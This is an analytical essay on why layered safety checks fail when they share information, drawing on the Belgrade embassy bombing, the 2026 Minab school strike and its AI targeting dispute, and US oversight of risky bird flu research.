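The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese model" is a well-known way of thinking about failures like this. As Perneger (2005) summarises it in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a series of barriers stands between a hazard and the harm it could cause. Each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, which open and close at random. Harm occurs when the holes happen to line up.

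A hole can be an active error, such as the officer's misuse of the map, or a latent one, such as a database that nobody has updated. The model is useful here because it directs attention to the whole organisation instead of the person who made the first mistake. But the holes in Belgrade lined up because the reviewers relied on the same coordinates and the same old address, whereas the model attributes such alignment to chance.

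Suppose, for illustration, that four checks each catch 80 percent of errors. If they fail independently, an error gets past all four with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent.

Now suppose that 10 percent of errors lie in data that all four checks share, so that none of them can catch these. For the remaining 90 percent, the checks work as before. The proportion missed is

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.101, or about 10.1 percent.

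That is more than 60 times as many. With a fifth check of the same kind, the process still misses about 10.0 percent of errors. But if the fifth check uses different data and catches 80 percent of all errors, including the shared ones, the process misses only about 2 percent.

Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. Each of the original four checks still catches 72 percent of all errors (80 percent of the 90 percent it can detect). Anyone who measured that and assumed the checks fail independently would expect the four together to miss about 0.6 percent of errors, but they miss 10.1 percent.

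Perneger surveyed 85 health care professionals who said they knew Reason's Swiss cheese model well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89 percent chose plugging a hole (fixing a weakness in an existing defense) and only 32 percent chose adding a slice (another layer of defense). Perneger counted both answers as correct. In a case like Belgrade, though, another review would do little unless it avoided the error the others shared.

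American officials promised to update the databases and to report whenever an embassy moved, which should reduce the number of shared errors. Tenet also wanted people who knew a city at first hand to sign off on the targets there, which would add a separate source of information. Hamre agreed in principle but warned that this would be much harder in a big war, recalling that American forces had processed 2,000 strikes a night during the Gulf War. An independent check often needs a particular person's time, so it may be dropped first when the volume of work rises.

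Reviews of research may likewise amount to a single check if they rely on AI models, benchmarks or datasets with a common origin. Suppose a laboratory asks four versions of the same base model to review a study, then runs a benchmark whose answer key another version helped to write. If the base model learned something false in training, all five checks could accept it, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the study is right. Models from different companies could also share errors if they learned from the same data. A laboratory could test how often this happens by planting known errors in some studies and recording whether the reviewers miss the same ones.

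## The Minab school strike, 2026: warnings that did not reach the decision

After the Belgrade bombing, American officials promised to keep their targeting databases up to date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had maintained one of the databases that listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. Nearly 27 years later, on 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It was the first day of the US and Israeli war against the country. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) in March that the DIA still had the school on file as a military target.

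In Belgrade, the CIA had the right organisation but picked the wrong building. In Minab, the missiles seem to have hit the building the planners chose, but the planners were mistaken about what it was for. They thought it belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Nearly everything known about the reviews comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and several of the stories may rely on the same few people.

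### The strike and the death toll

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, collected the testimony of a teacher who survived. The teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 in the morning and the second less than a minute later. The staff had just dismissed the children because the war had begun, and many were still waiting for their parents. Airwars identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

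The first Iranian reports gave lower death tolls. Airwars lists one from within hours of the strike that gave 40 deaths, and one from the next day that gave 149 pupils killed. Later totals from other sources range from 156 to 182. The lowest came in April from Minab's prosecutor, who counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. That count replaced an earlier figure of 168, which Amnesty International (2026) had used in March. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reported that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations spoke of at least 175 deaths. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cited Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor and Airwars worked from names, so their figures are probably the most accurate, although Airwars drew partly on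 the prosecutor's list.

The school had both boys and girls, though many reports call it a girls' school. Boys used the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

### How a military building became a school

The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times found from satellite images that the Iranians fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. They also removed the watchtowers nearby, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed the school inside the same walled compound as the base, which may explain how a hurried analyst could mistake the two for one site.

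The school could be found without satellite imagery because it had kept a public website for years, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed.

None of this changed the DIA's entry. One likely reason is that the agency had focused on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer. Embassies had also been a low priority in 1999.

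The database also dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies. So the Minab entry was probably one of many outdated entries, and the Pentagon had known about the general problem for at least six years.

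### The analyst's note of 2019

In 2019 one analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets, and the note never reached the commanders. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it.

The note shows that the American military had in some sense already found the mistake, but the note stayed in a file for about seven years. In Belgrade, one officer's doubts at least got as far as a telephone call to the right headquarters. Officials have not explained whether the analyst also had a duty to tell the keepers of the target database, or whether those people had any routine for checking the other tool.

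### Reviews that left the entry alone

According to The Decoder's summary, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It is not clear what the reviewers looked at. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019.

That date is odd. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. According to that summary, the separating walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If these dates are roughly right, the planners' old picture may well have shown a school, and its age would be only part of the explanation. Someone also had to look at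 the picture and ask what the building was now used for, as the analyst did in the same year.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports former military officials' view that people with outdated information would hardly doubt the site unless they compared new images with older ones. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the successor to the mapping agency whose analyst helped to check the Belgrade coordinates. In March, investigators did not yet understand why this had not happened.

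Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, also had the option of vetting the intelligence on the target, but it remains unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

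### The last days and the approval

The school was a deliberate target in the technical sense, meaning that the strike on it was planned in advance. According to Albergotti, Central Command would have had the compound on a list that the United States built up over decades and that military lawyers could review. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers would normally recheck each target. If something seemed wrong, they could ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether they did so for Minab.

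These reviewers had many targets to check. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 within 24 hours. Approving so many at once caused the shortage of time. The hurry was partly a choice, because Washington helped to choose the day the war began, and a fixed building that has been on a list for years does not need a decision within hours, as a moving missile launcher might.

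CNN reported the most serious allegation in July. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were repeated calls to verify the old intelligence again. Two of the sources said the commanders had done this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the school strike.

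If that is accurate, the people approving the strike knew that the file was old, but not necessarily that it was wrong. A commander facing hundreds of old files, most of them probably still correct, might have seen the warnings as routine. This makes the decision easier to understand, but it is also a reason to send someone to check, since a reviewer cannot tell from a file's age whether the site has become a school.

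Staff responsible for preventing civilian harm might have routinely asked about civilians. Congress created a Pentagon office in 2022 to prevent mistaken attacks on civilians. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut this work, Central Command had one person assigned to it when the war began, according to the NPR reporting in Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, the team previously had ten people, staff for such work across the Pentagon fell by roughly 90 percent to fewer than 20, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site.

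The cuts were not clearly the cause, because even ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days. How much they could have helped would have depended on how much of the list they had covered in the preceding years. Still, a larger team would have had more chances to notice a school, and staff whose job is to look for civilians may search in places that a targeting officer does not, such as local websites.

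The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have no pilot who could check the target before impact. No published account mentions anyone watching the school that morning.

The four conditions for an effective check come out as follows. Some of these verdicts are inferences, since officials have disclosed so little.

| Stage | Information | Authority | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
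| Analyst's note, 2019 | Yes, the analyst had seen the changes | No, the note could not alter the target database | Yes, years | Yes |
| Later reviews of the building | Probably available, but nobody used it | Probably, through a request to correct the entry | Yes, before the war | No, if the reviewers reused the old file |
| Review in the last 24 to 48 hours | Only if someone obtained new images | Yes, reviewers could flag a target | Very little | Doubtful |
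| Commanders' approval | Partial: they had warnings about age, but not the note | Yes | Little, mostly by choice | No, they depended on the same intelligence |
| Civilian harm staff | None, since they did not see the site | Mainly advice | Almost none | Potentially yes |

Nobody had all four at once. An analyst knew about the school, and commanders could stop the strike. With a working channel between them, they might have formed one effective check.

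### Three faults that need different remedies

The label "outdated intelligence" covers three faults here, and fixing one of them would leave the other two in place.

The 2019 note did not reach the people who keep the target list. Linking the tools would fix this, as would a rule that whoever flags a change must notify those people and get an answer from them. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school, so either fix alone might have been enough.

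The later reviews revalidated the entry without new evidence. Each one presumably made the entry look more reliable, because a target that several people have confirmed seems safer than one that a single person confirmed long ago. But if the reviewers all used the same file, they shared its error, as the reviewers did in Belgrade. A list could guard against this by showing the date of the newest evidence next to the date of the last signature. Readers could then see, for example, that an entry approved last month relied on a photograph from 2019.

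The bypassed warnings are a case of people using authority to skip a check. Better data would not have fixed this, because the system had apparently worked as designed and flagged the intelligence as too old. Commanders could approve the strikes anyway. The Pentagon could make the warning binding by blocking approval of a fixed target until somebody has looked at recent evidence.

One reasonable objection to such a gate is that commanders sometimes have to act on imperfect information. A strict gate over thousands of stale files could also hold up an entire campaign, and people would soon find ways around it. A compromise would let a named commander override the warning for a particular target and record a reason. That would have slowed a blanket decision made for speed, and a commander would have found it awkward to record "expediency" as the reason for a fixed building inside an old base.

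The faults also interact, so CNN's report does not by itself prove that obeying the warnings would have saved the school. If commanders had ordered a new review, and reviewers had used the old imagery and database entry as earlier ones apparently did, the reviewers would have confirmed the target again, with a more recent date on the file. The outcome would have depended on whether the review brought in new evidence.

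Research can fail in each of these ways. Someone may record a flaw in a dataset on a discussion page that later users never open. A second reviewer may rerun the first reviewer's tests on the same data. A manager with a deadline may approve a study that an automatic check has marked as unverified. An AI system that reads every linked record could help with the first problem, but it would not stop the manager from approving the study.

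### What the duty to verify adds

The laws of war bear on this case mainly through the duty to verify a target. Sari divides that duty into parts that include gathering information and assessing how reliable it is. An old file can mislead a commander who has no reason to doubt it, but a commander who has seen a warning about its age will find it harder to argue that the staff did everything feasible to verify the target.

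Human Rights Watch argued in March that the United States had plainly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school, and Amnesty International reached the same conclusion. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and thought that leaving the database out of date was worse than simple negligence. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

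Whether the strike was a crime depends partly on what particular people knew, which the published evidence does not settle. It is much clearer that a check was feasible, because the building had been a school for most of a decade and the check needed only a recent image or a web search.

### The dispute over AI

Within days of the strike, people suspected that AI had been involved. The military had used the Maven Smart System, a program from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in March that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a part at Minab.

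Albergotti's sources, speaking that same month, blamed human analysts, who they said had missed small changes in the satellite images and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it. They said Maven was mostly useful for unknown or moving targets, and the base was a known, fixed target. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it can take in much more material than human analysts.

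Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role to AI. By then the official review was mostly finished, and officials involved in it listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, together with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. In Erfan's summary, Maven had cut the time to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some people at Central Command had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

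The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong entry was there long before anyone used Maven in this war, so the original mistake was human. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the findings reported beneath it. Maven could still have contributed to the disaster. If officers believed it would catch bad data, they had less reason to look for it themselves. Some officers seem to have relied on the software in this way, much as reviewers relied on one another before the Belgrade bombing.

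Palantir's defence is therefore partly right, because a tool that was not designed to check intelligence has not malfunctioned when it passes on bad intelligence. The defence leaves open who, if anyone, told the users what the tool could not do.

Albergotti's claim about AI also holds only if the software has evidence beyond the DIA's entry, which it would otherwise repeat. Software that compares new images with old ones, or searches the web, might well have found the school. The advantage comes from the additional evidence, which an analyst with an internet connection could also have had.

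Accounts conflict on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did when the military used it within Maven. The Decoder reported that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. None of these accounts links Claude specifically to the Minab file.

The strike might have happened without any AI. President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, and a naval base could easily have been on a shorter list. Slower work would have given the final reviewers more time for each target, which matters, but earlier reviewers had years and still left the entry unchanged. The best case against Maven is about scale. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review the intelligence, and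 that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who founded the AI centre at CNA, said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that type of error.

### Whether the new checks are independent

Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's September reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The program can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence (information anyone can obtain) and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before approval.

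This adds an independent check only if Maven compares the DIA's entry with evidence that the original analysts did not supply, such as a new satellite image, an online map or a school's own website. Rechecking the entry for consistency would repeat the revalidation that failed before. The open-source material is therefore probably the most valuable of the changes. It would likely have exposed the error at Minab, though it will help less with a small clinic that has no website or a building whose use changed recently.

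Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. When it finds a school, someone still has to get the entry changed, or the next person who draws up a list from the database may pick the same building again. The new checks mostly address entries being revalidated without new evidence. A discovery in one system could still fail to reach another, as happened with the analyst's note.

Commanders also keep the decision, as the Pentagon stresses, so they can presumably dismiss Maven's flags as they reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings. The more false alarms there are, the more tempting that will be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, and that Maven flags 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980. It would produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Checking all 114 at an hour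 each would take an analyst 114 hours. On the first day of a war, a commander might well decide to skip the checks, and for any one flag that would usually do no harm.

Maven's new check for stale data could also weaken the human reviews if it works well. Some officers relied on Maven to catch stale data before it had this function, and they now have a better reason to do so. Planting known schools and clinics in practice target lists would show how often the program and the analysts miss the same ones, but neither Central Command nor Palantir has published such a test.

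### An investigation that has not come out

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. Central Command then kept it, and an American official told Cohen that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that a group of Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week in July. In October, according to Crust News' account of a Bloomberg story, advisers to Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

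The delay affects the military as well as the public, because assessment is the stage at which a force can learn from a mistake before repeating it. American forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages. They finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that commanders had not ordered this third stage by early July, and called that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

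Officially, the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and the two could not run together. One of Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead. There may have been another motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment of this kind contradicted Trump's statements about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source told CNN that senior leaders did not want a repeat.

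Investigators also interviewed the people involved in the strike. According to CNN's sources, Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still ordering attacks on Iran avoid the same mistakes.

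## Bird flu research since 2011: oversight from funding to publication

Someone could still have called off the Belgrade and Minab strikes shortly before they happened if the right information had arrived. Research may offer no such moment, because the last formal decision is usually whether to publish, and by then the researchers have finished the work. The American government's biosecurity advisers ran into this problem in 2011, when they saw two bird flu studies only after the researchers had submitted them to journals. Since then, successive administrations have tried to move the important decisions earlier. People did all of this research, so the history shows how oversight at several stages works before automation adds volume and speed.

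H5N1 is an avian influenza virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By 2011, about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died. Scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each made a modified virus that spread between ferrets. Health officials could use the results to prepare for a similar virus that arose naturally, but someone else might use them to start a pandemic. Biosecurity specialists call research with both kinds of application *dual-use*.

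### Who had approved the work

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for both studies. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints NIH statements from the time, along with other official documents. The work also fell under the Select Agent Program, through which federal agencies inspect laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The advisers who later reviewed the studies found that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

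Several stages of oversight already existed, and they seem to have worked as intended. Funders judged whether the science was worth paying for, and inspectors judged whether the laboratories could contain the virus. But no federal policy yet required regular reviews of whether other people could misuse the results.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the health department and other agencies, did consider misuse. The government asked it in autumn 2011 to review two manuscripts "already submitted for publication", according to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*. The board gave the journals and their peer reviewers some of the credit for noticing the danger at this last stage. The earlier stages had not included a check for it.

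### What the board recommended, and why it changed its mind

According to the journal *Science*'s account on Bionity, the board asked the journal on 30 November 2011 to delete details of the methods and mutations from Fouchier's paper, and put the request in writing the next day. On 20 December NIH announced the board's advice that the journals could publish the general conclusions of both papers, but should leave out anything that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The board's members all agreed and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

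The advice was not binding. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier's team disagreed with it but sent *Science* a revised version. In January the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this type of experiment, but it lasted about a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva for two days in February. They read the full and the shortened papers under tight security and concluded that shortening them would not work. Health laboratories in many countries would need the missing details, and nobody had a system for sharing them confidentially. The researchers had also used familiar methods, so some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed.

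At the end of March, the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full and, by 12 votes to 6, recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term. The authors had clarified their results since December, and the board had received a classified security briefing and unpublished information about the virus in nature. Its members also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed, and might cooperate less on influenza.

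The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would still directly help someone who wanted to do harm. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a newly transmissible virus in time. Both groups had the same documents and briefings, so they differed in judgement rather than information. The change between December and March is harder to classify. New information explains some of it, but the drawbacks of secrecy had also become clearer, and those would have been much the same whatever the papers contained.

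The health secretary accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why so little was left to control

A dangerous virus can escape by accident, or someone can make it on purpose. Publication has no effect on the risk that an existing virus will escape. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the modified viruses were already in laboratory freezers. The WHO participants saw no point in destroying them and recommended leaving them there while the authorities reviewed the safety rules.

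Withholding a paper can make deliberate misuse harder, but it could not have done much here, because the board itself wanted to publish the most important fact, that such a virus was possible. The authors, editors, peer reviewers and board members also had access to the details, and the WHO participants read them too. Each additional reader made a leak somewhat more likely, although there is no sign that one occurred.

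An air strike usually has one point of no return, in Roorda's sense, but this research had two. The first was the making of the virus, which both groups had done before the board became involved. The second was the spread of the information, which happened gradually as more people learned of the work.

The review still achieved something. It delayed publication by several months and led the authors to clarify their papers. If the methods had been new, or fewer people had seen them, removing the details might have given real protection. But the board had little influence over the main decision, which was whether to do the experiments. It said itself that agencies should identify such problems early in the research, rather than when a manuscript is ready. (AI companies face a related problem when they decide whether to release a model that they have already trained.)

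### Giving the decision to funders

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. The policy required federal agencies to check the proposals and progress reports of projects they carried out or funded for such research. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of result, such as making one of them spread more easily.

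An agency that found a problem could ask for changes to the experiment, write safety measures into the grant, or refuse or end the funding. It could also ask the authors to leave details out of a paper, or consider classifying the work. It had less power once a project had started, because if it could not change the grant, it had to ask the institution to cooperate voluntarily.

The list of 15 made the policy easy to apply, but it left a lot out. It included two entries for influenza and no coronavirus. Another policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions a formal role in the reviews.

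Also in 2014, the government paused new funding for *gain-of-function* studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Gain-of-function experiments alter an infectious agent so that, for example, it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Officials only have to recognise the type of experiment to apply a pause, so it also stops projects that a closer look might have cleared.

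The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing projects one at a time. NIH or another funding agency within the department picked out proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. A department committee then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which decided whether to fund the project. This review took place before the experiment, a condition the 2011 review had failed to meet.

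By early 2023, however, only three projects had reached the committee. Perhaps very few researchers proposed such work, or perhaps the funding agencies seldom recognised it or interpreted the definition narrowly. The committee depended on the agencies to refer projects, so it could not easily discover what they had missed.

The advisory board examined the whole system in a report to the government (NSABB, 2023). It concluded that the dual-use policies had achieved their original aim of sharing oversight between federal agencies and institutions, but only for a small fraction of life sciences research, because their scope was narrow. It also found that no framework like the one from 2017 existed for pathogens of animals or plants. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times that the board had started discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside to deal with the pandemic.

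### A broader policy that never took effect

In May 2024, the White House announced a policy meant to cover research from the first proposal to publication. Researchers would assess their own plans, their institutions would check the assessments, and federal agencies would decide on funding, with an additional review for the most dangerous projects. The policy would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

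Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the new policy an A minus in The New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers ever reject a project or require changes to it.

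Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had by then drawn up plans and procedures for the 2024 rules.

The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page, NIH identified some projects and told all grant holders to check their own work for others by 30 June 2025. NIH relied on the researchers because they knew their own day-to-day work, though they also had the most to lose by reporting it.

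The White House then missed its deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026.

### Who can stop what under the 2026 policy

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the same seven types of result as the 2012 policy, almost word for word. Under the 2012 policy, they led to a review if the work involved one of 15 agents. Under the 2026 policy, they can apply to any biological agent, and the government will not fund the work if it could also seriously harm society. The policy calls such work *dangerous gain-of-function research*.

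Research that only might produce such a result is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may fund it after a new federal review body has checked that it is not in the prohibited category.

| Stage | Who decides | On what information | With what power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The lead researcher, who must state in writing whether the work is covered | The researcher's own knowledge of the plan | Can change or withdraw the plan |
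| Institution | A committee of at least five experts, and an official who certifies the application | The plan, and a risk-benefit analysis that the committee writes with the researcher | Can decline to certify the application |
| Federal review | One review body for the whole government | The full risk assessment, plus anything that security and other agencies share | Makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days |
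| Funding | The federal agency | The proposal, the written statements and the recommendation | Must refuse prohibited work and may refuse the rest |
| During the work | The researcher continuously, and the committee at least once a year | Results as they arrive | The researcher must halt at once if the work may have become prohibited, and report it within 24 hours |
| Publication | The authors and the journal | The manuscript and any precautions that the authors describe | Editors can refuse it, and grant conditions can limit what authors disclose |

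Unlike in 2011, most of the control over this research now comes before the experiment. Journals can choose whether to examine such papers more strictly, but a funder can require a plan for handling sensitive information before the researchers have any results. The policy also covers approved work that changes along the way. A researcher who gets an unexpected result has to stop, and if the researcher fails to recognise and report it, both the researcher and the institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

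A researcher may not recognise the danger, though, and the other stages depend heavily on the researcher's account. The institution's committee writes the risk assessment with the researcher, and the federal body reads it. If the researcher honestly misunderstands the risk, the mistake could pass through every stage, as the wrong coordinates did in Belgrade. The federal body has some protection against this because its members come from many fields and because security agencies can give it their own information. Funding agencies must also look for risky proposals that researchers have not declared as risky.

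The federal body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of researchers' statements that their work is not covered. If 1,000 researchers sign such a statement and eight are wrong, an audit of 250 would on average include two of the eight, so even perfect auditors would miss the other six. The audit might still deter deliberate lies, since the penalties are severe, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes.

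The system was still not in operation in late November 2026. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told institutions that projects already paused would stay paused until agencies issued guidance and set up the review body. The deadlines for these steps fell in October and mid-November. Later in November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and told its researchers to watch for agency guidance. Some projects had therefore been waiting well over a year for a review that should normally take 90 days.

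### Too loose and too strict

Some critics say the rules have missed dangerous work, and others say the rules obstruct safe work. Both can be right, because a rule can apply to the wrong work as well as being too strict or too weak.

The case that oversight was too loose rests mostly on the narrow 2012 list and the three projects reviewed under the 2017 framework. Some researchers wanted to take these decisions away from the funding agencies altogether. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill in Congress, would set up a separate board in the executive branch to review proposed federal funding. The 2026 review body is a step towards this, but the funding agencies set it up and keep the final decision.

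The 2025 suspension is the best evidence that the rules burden safe work. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to pathogens. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the new policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

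The counts of three and 40 projects measure different things, because the 2017 framework covered only potential pandemic pathogens and the 2025 order used a much broader definition. Neither count shows how many projects were dangerous. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to examine a sample of both the projects that researchers or agencies had flagged and those that no one had.

A list is easy to follow but misses whatever is not on it. The 2026 policy replaces the list with predictions of consequences, which cover more but are much less certain. Lipsitch, by now at Stanford, said the policy could be either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Reasonable researchers could disagree about whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a forbidden result, even though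 the government calls the policy a "single, clear standard". One researcher might avoid a useful study while another went ahead with a dangerous one. The agencies' guidance may reduce this disagreement.

The policy should produce better evidence than its predecessors did. It requires the federal body to publish an annual report on its recommendations and agencies to suggest improvements to the process. If the reports include the number of rejections and the reasons for changes, readers may finally be able to judge whether the reviews alter the research or mostly add paperwork.

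### Work that the government does not pay for

All these policies get most of their force from federal funding. When Boston University faced questions in 2022 about a study of a modified virus, its officials said the federal rules did not cover the experiment because the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

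The 2026 policy would cover a similar case slightly better. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must now look for dangerous work in all its laboratories and report it to its main funding agency once a year. But the policy bans only federal funding of such work, and merely encourages institutions to prevent or stop dangerous work funded in other ways. An annual report could also arrive after the experiment has ended, so the agency, like the reviewers in 2011, could learn of the work too late to prevent it. A private company with no federal funding doesn't have to report anything, although ignoring the policy may hurt its chances of getting federal money later.

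Stopping all such research would take new laws, according to the policy. It leaves private funding to a working group. A related control on materials has the same gap, because a separate policy will require only federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow screening rules. Screening could be a valuable check because a supplier sees the actual order as well as what the researcher says about it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress needs to extend the requirement beyond federal grantees.

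The 2026 policy also does not restrict most computer work. Researchers may use software to design new biological agents without breaking the funding ban, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

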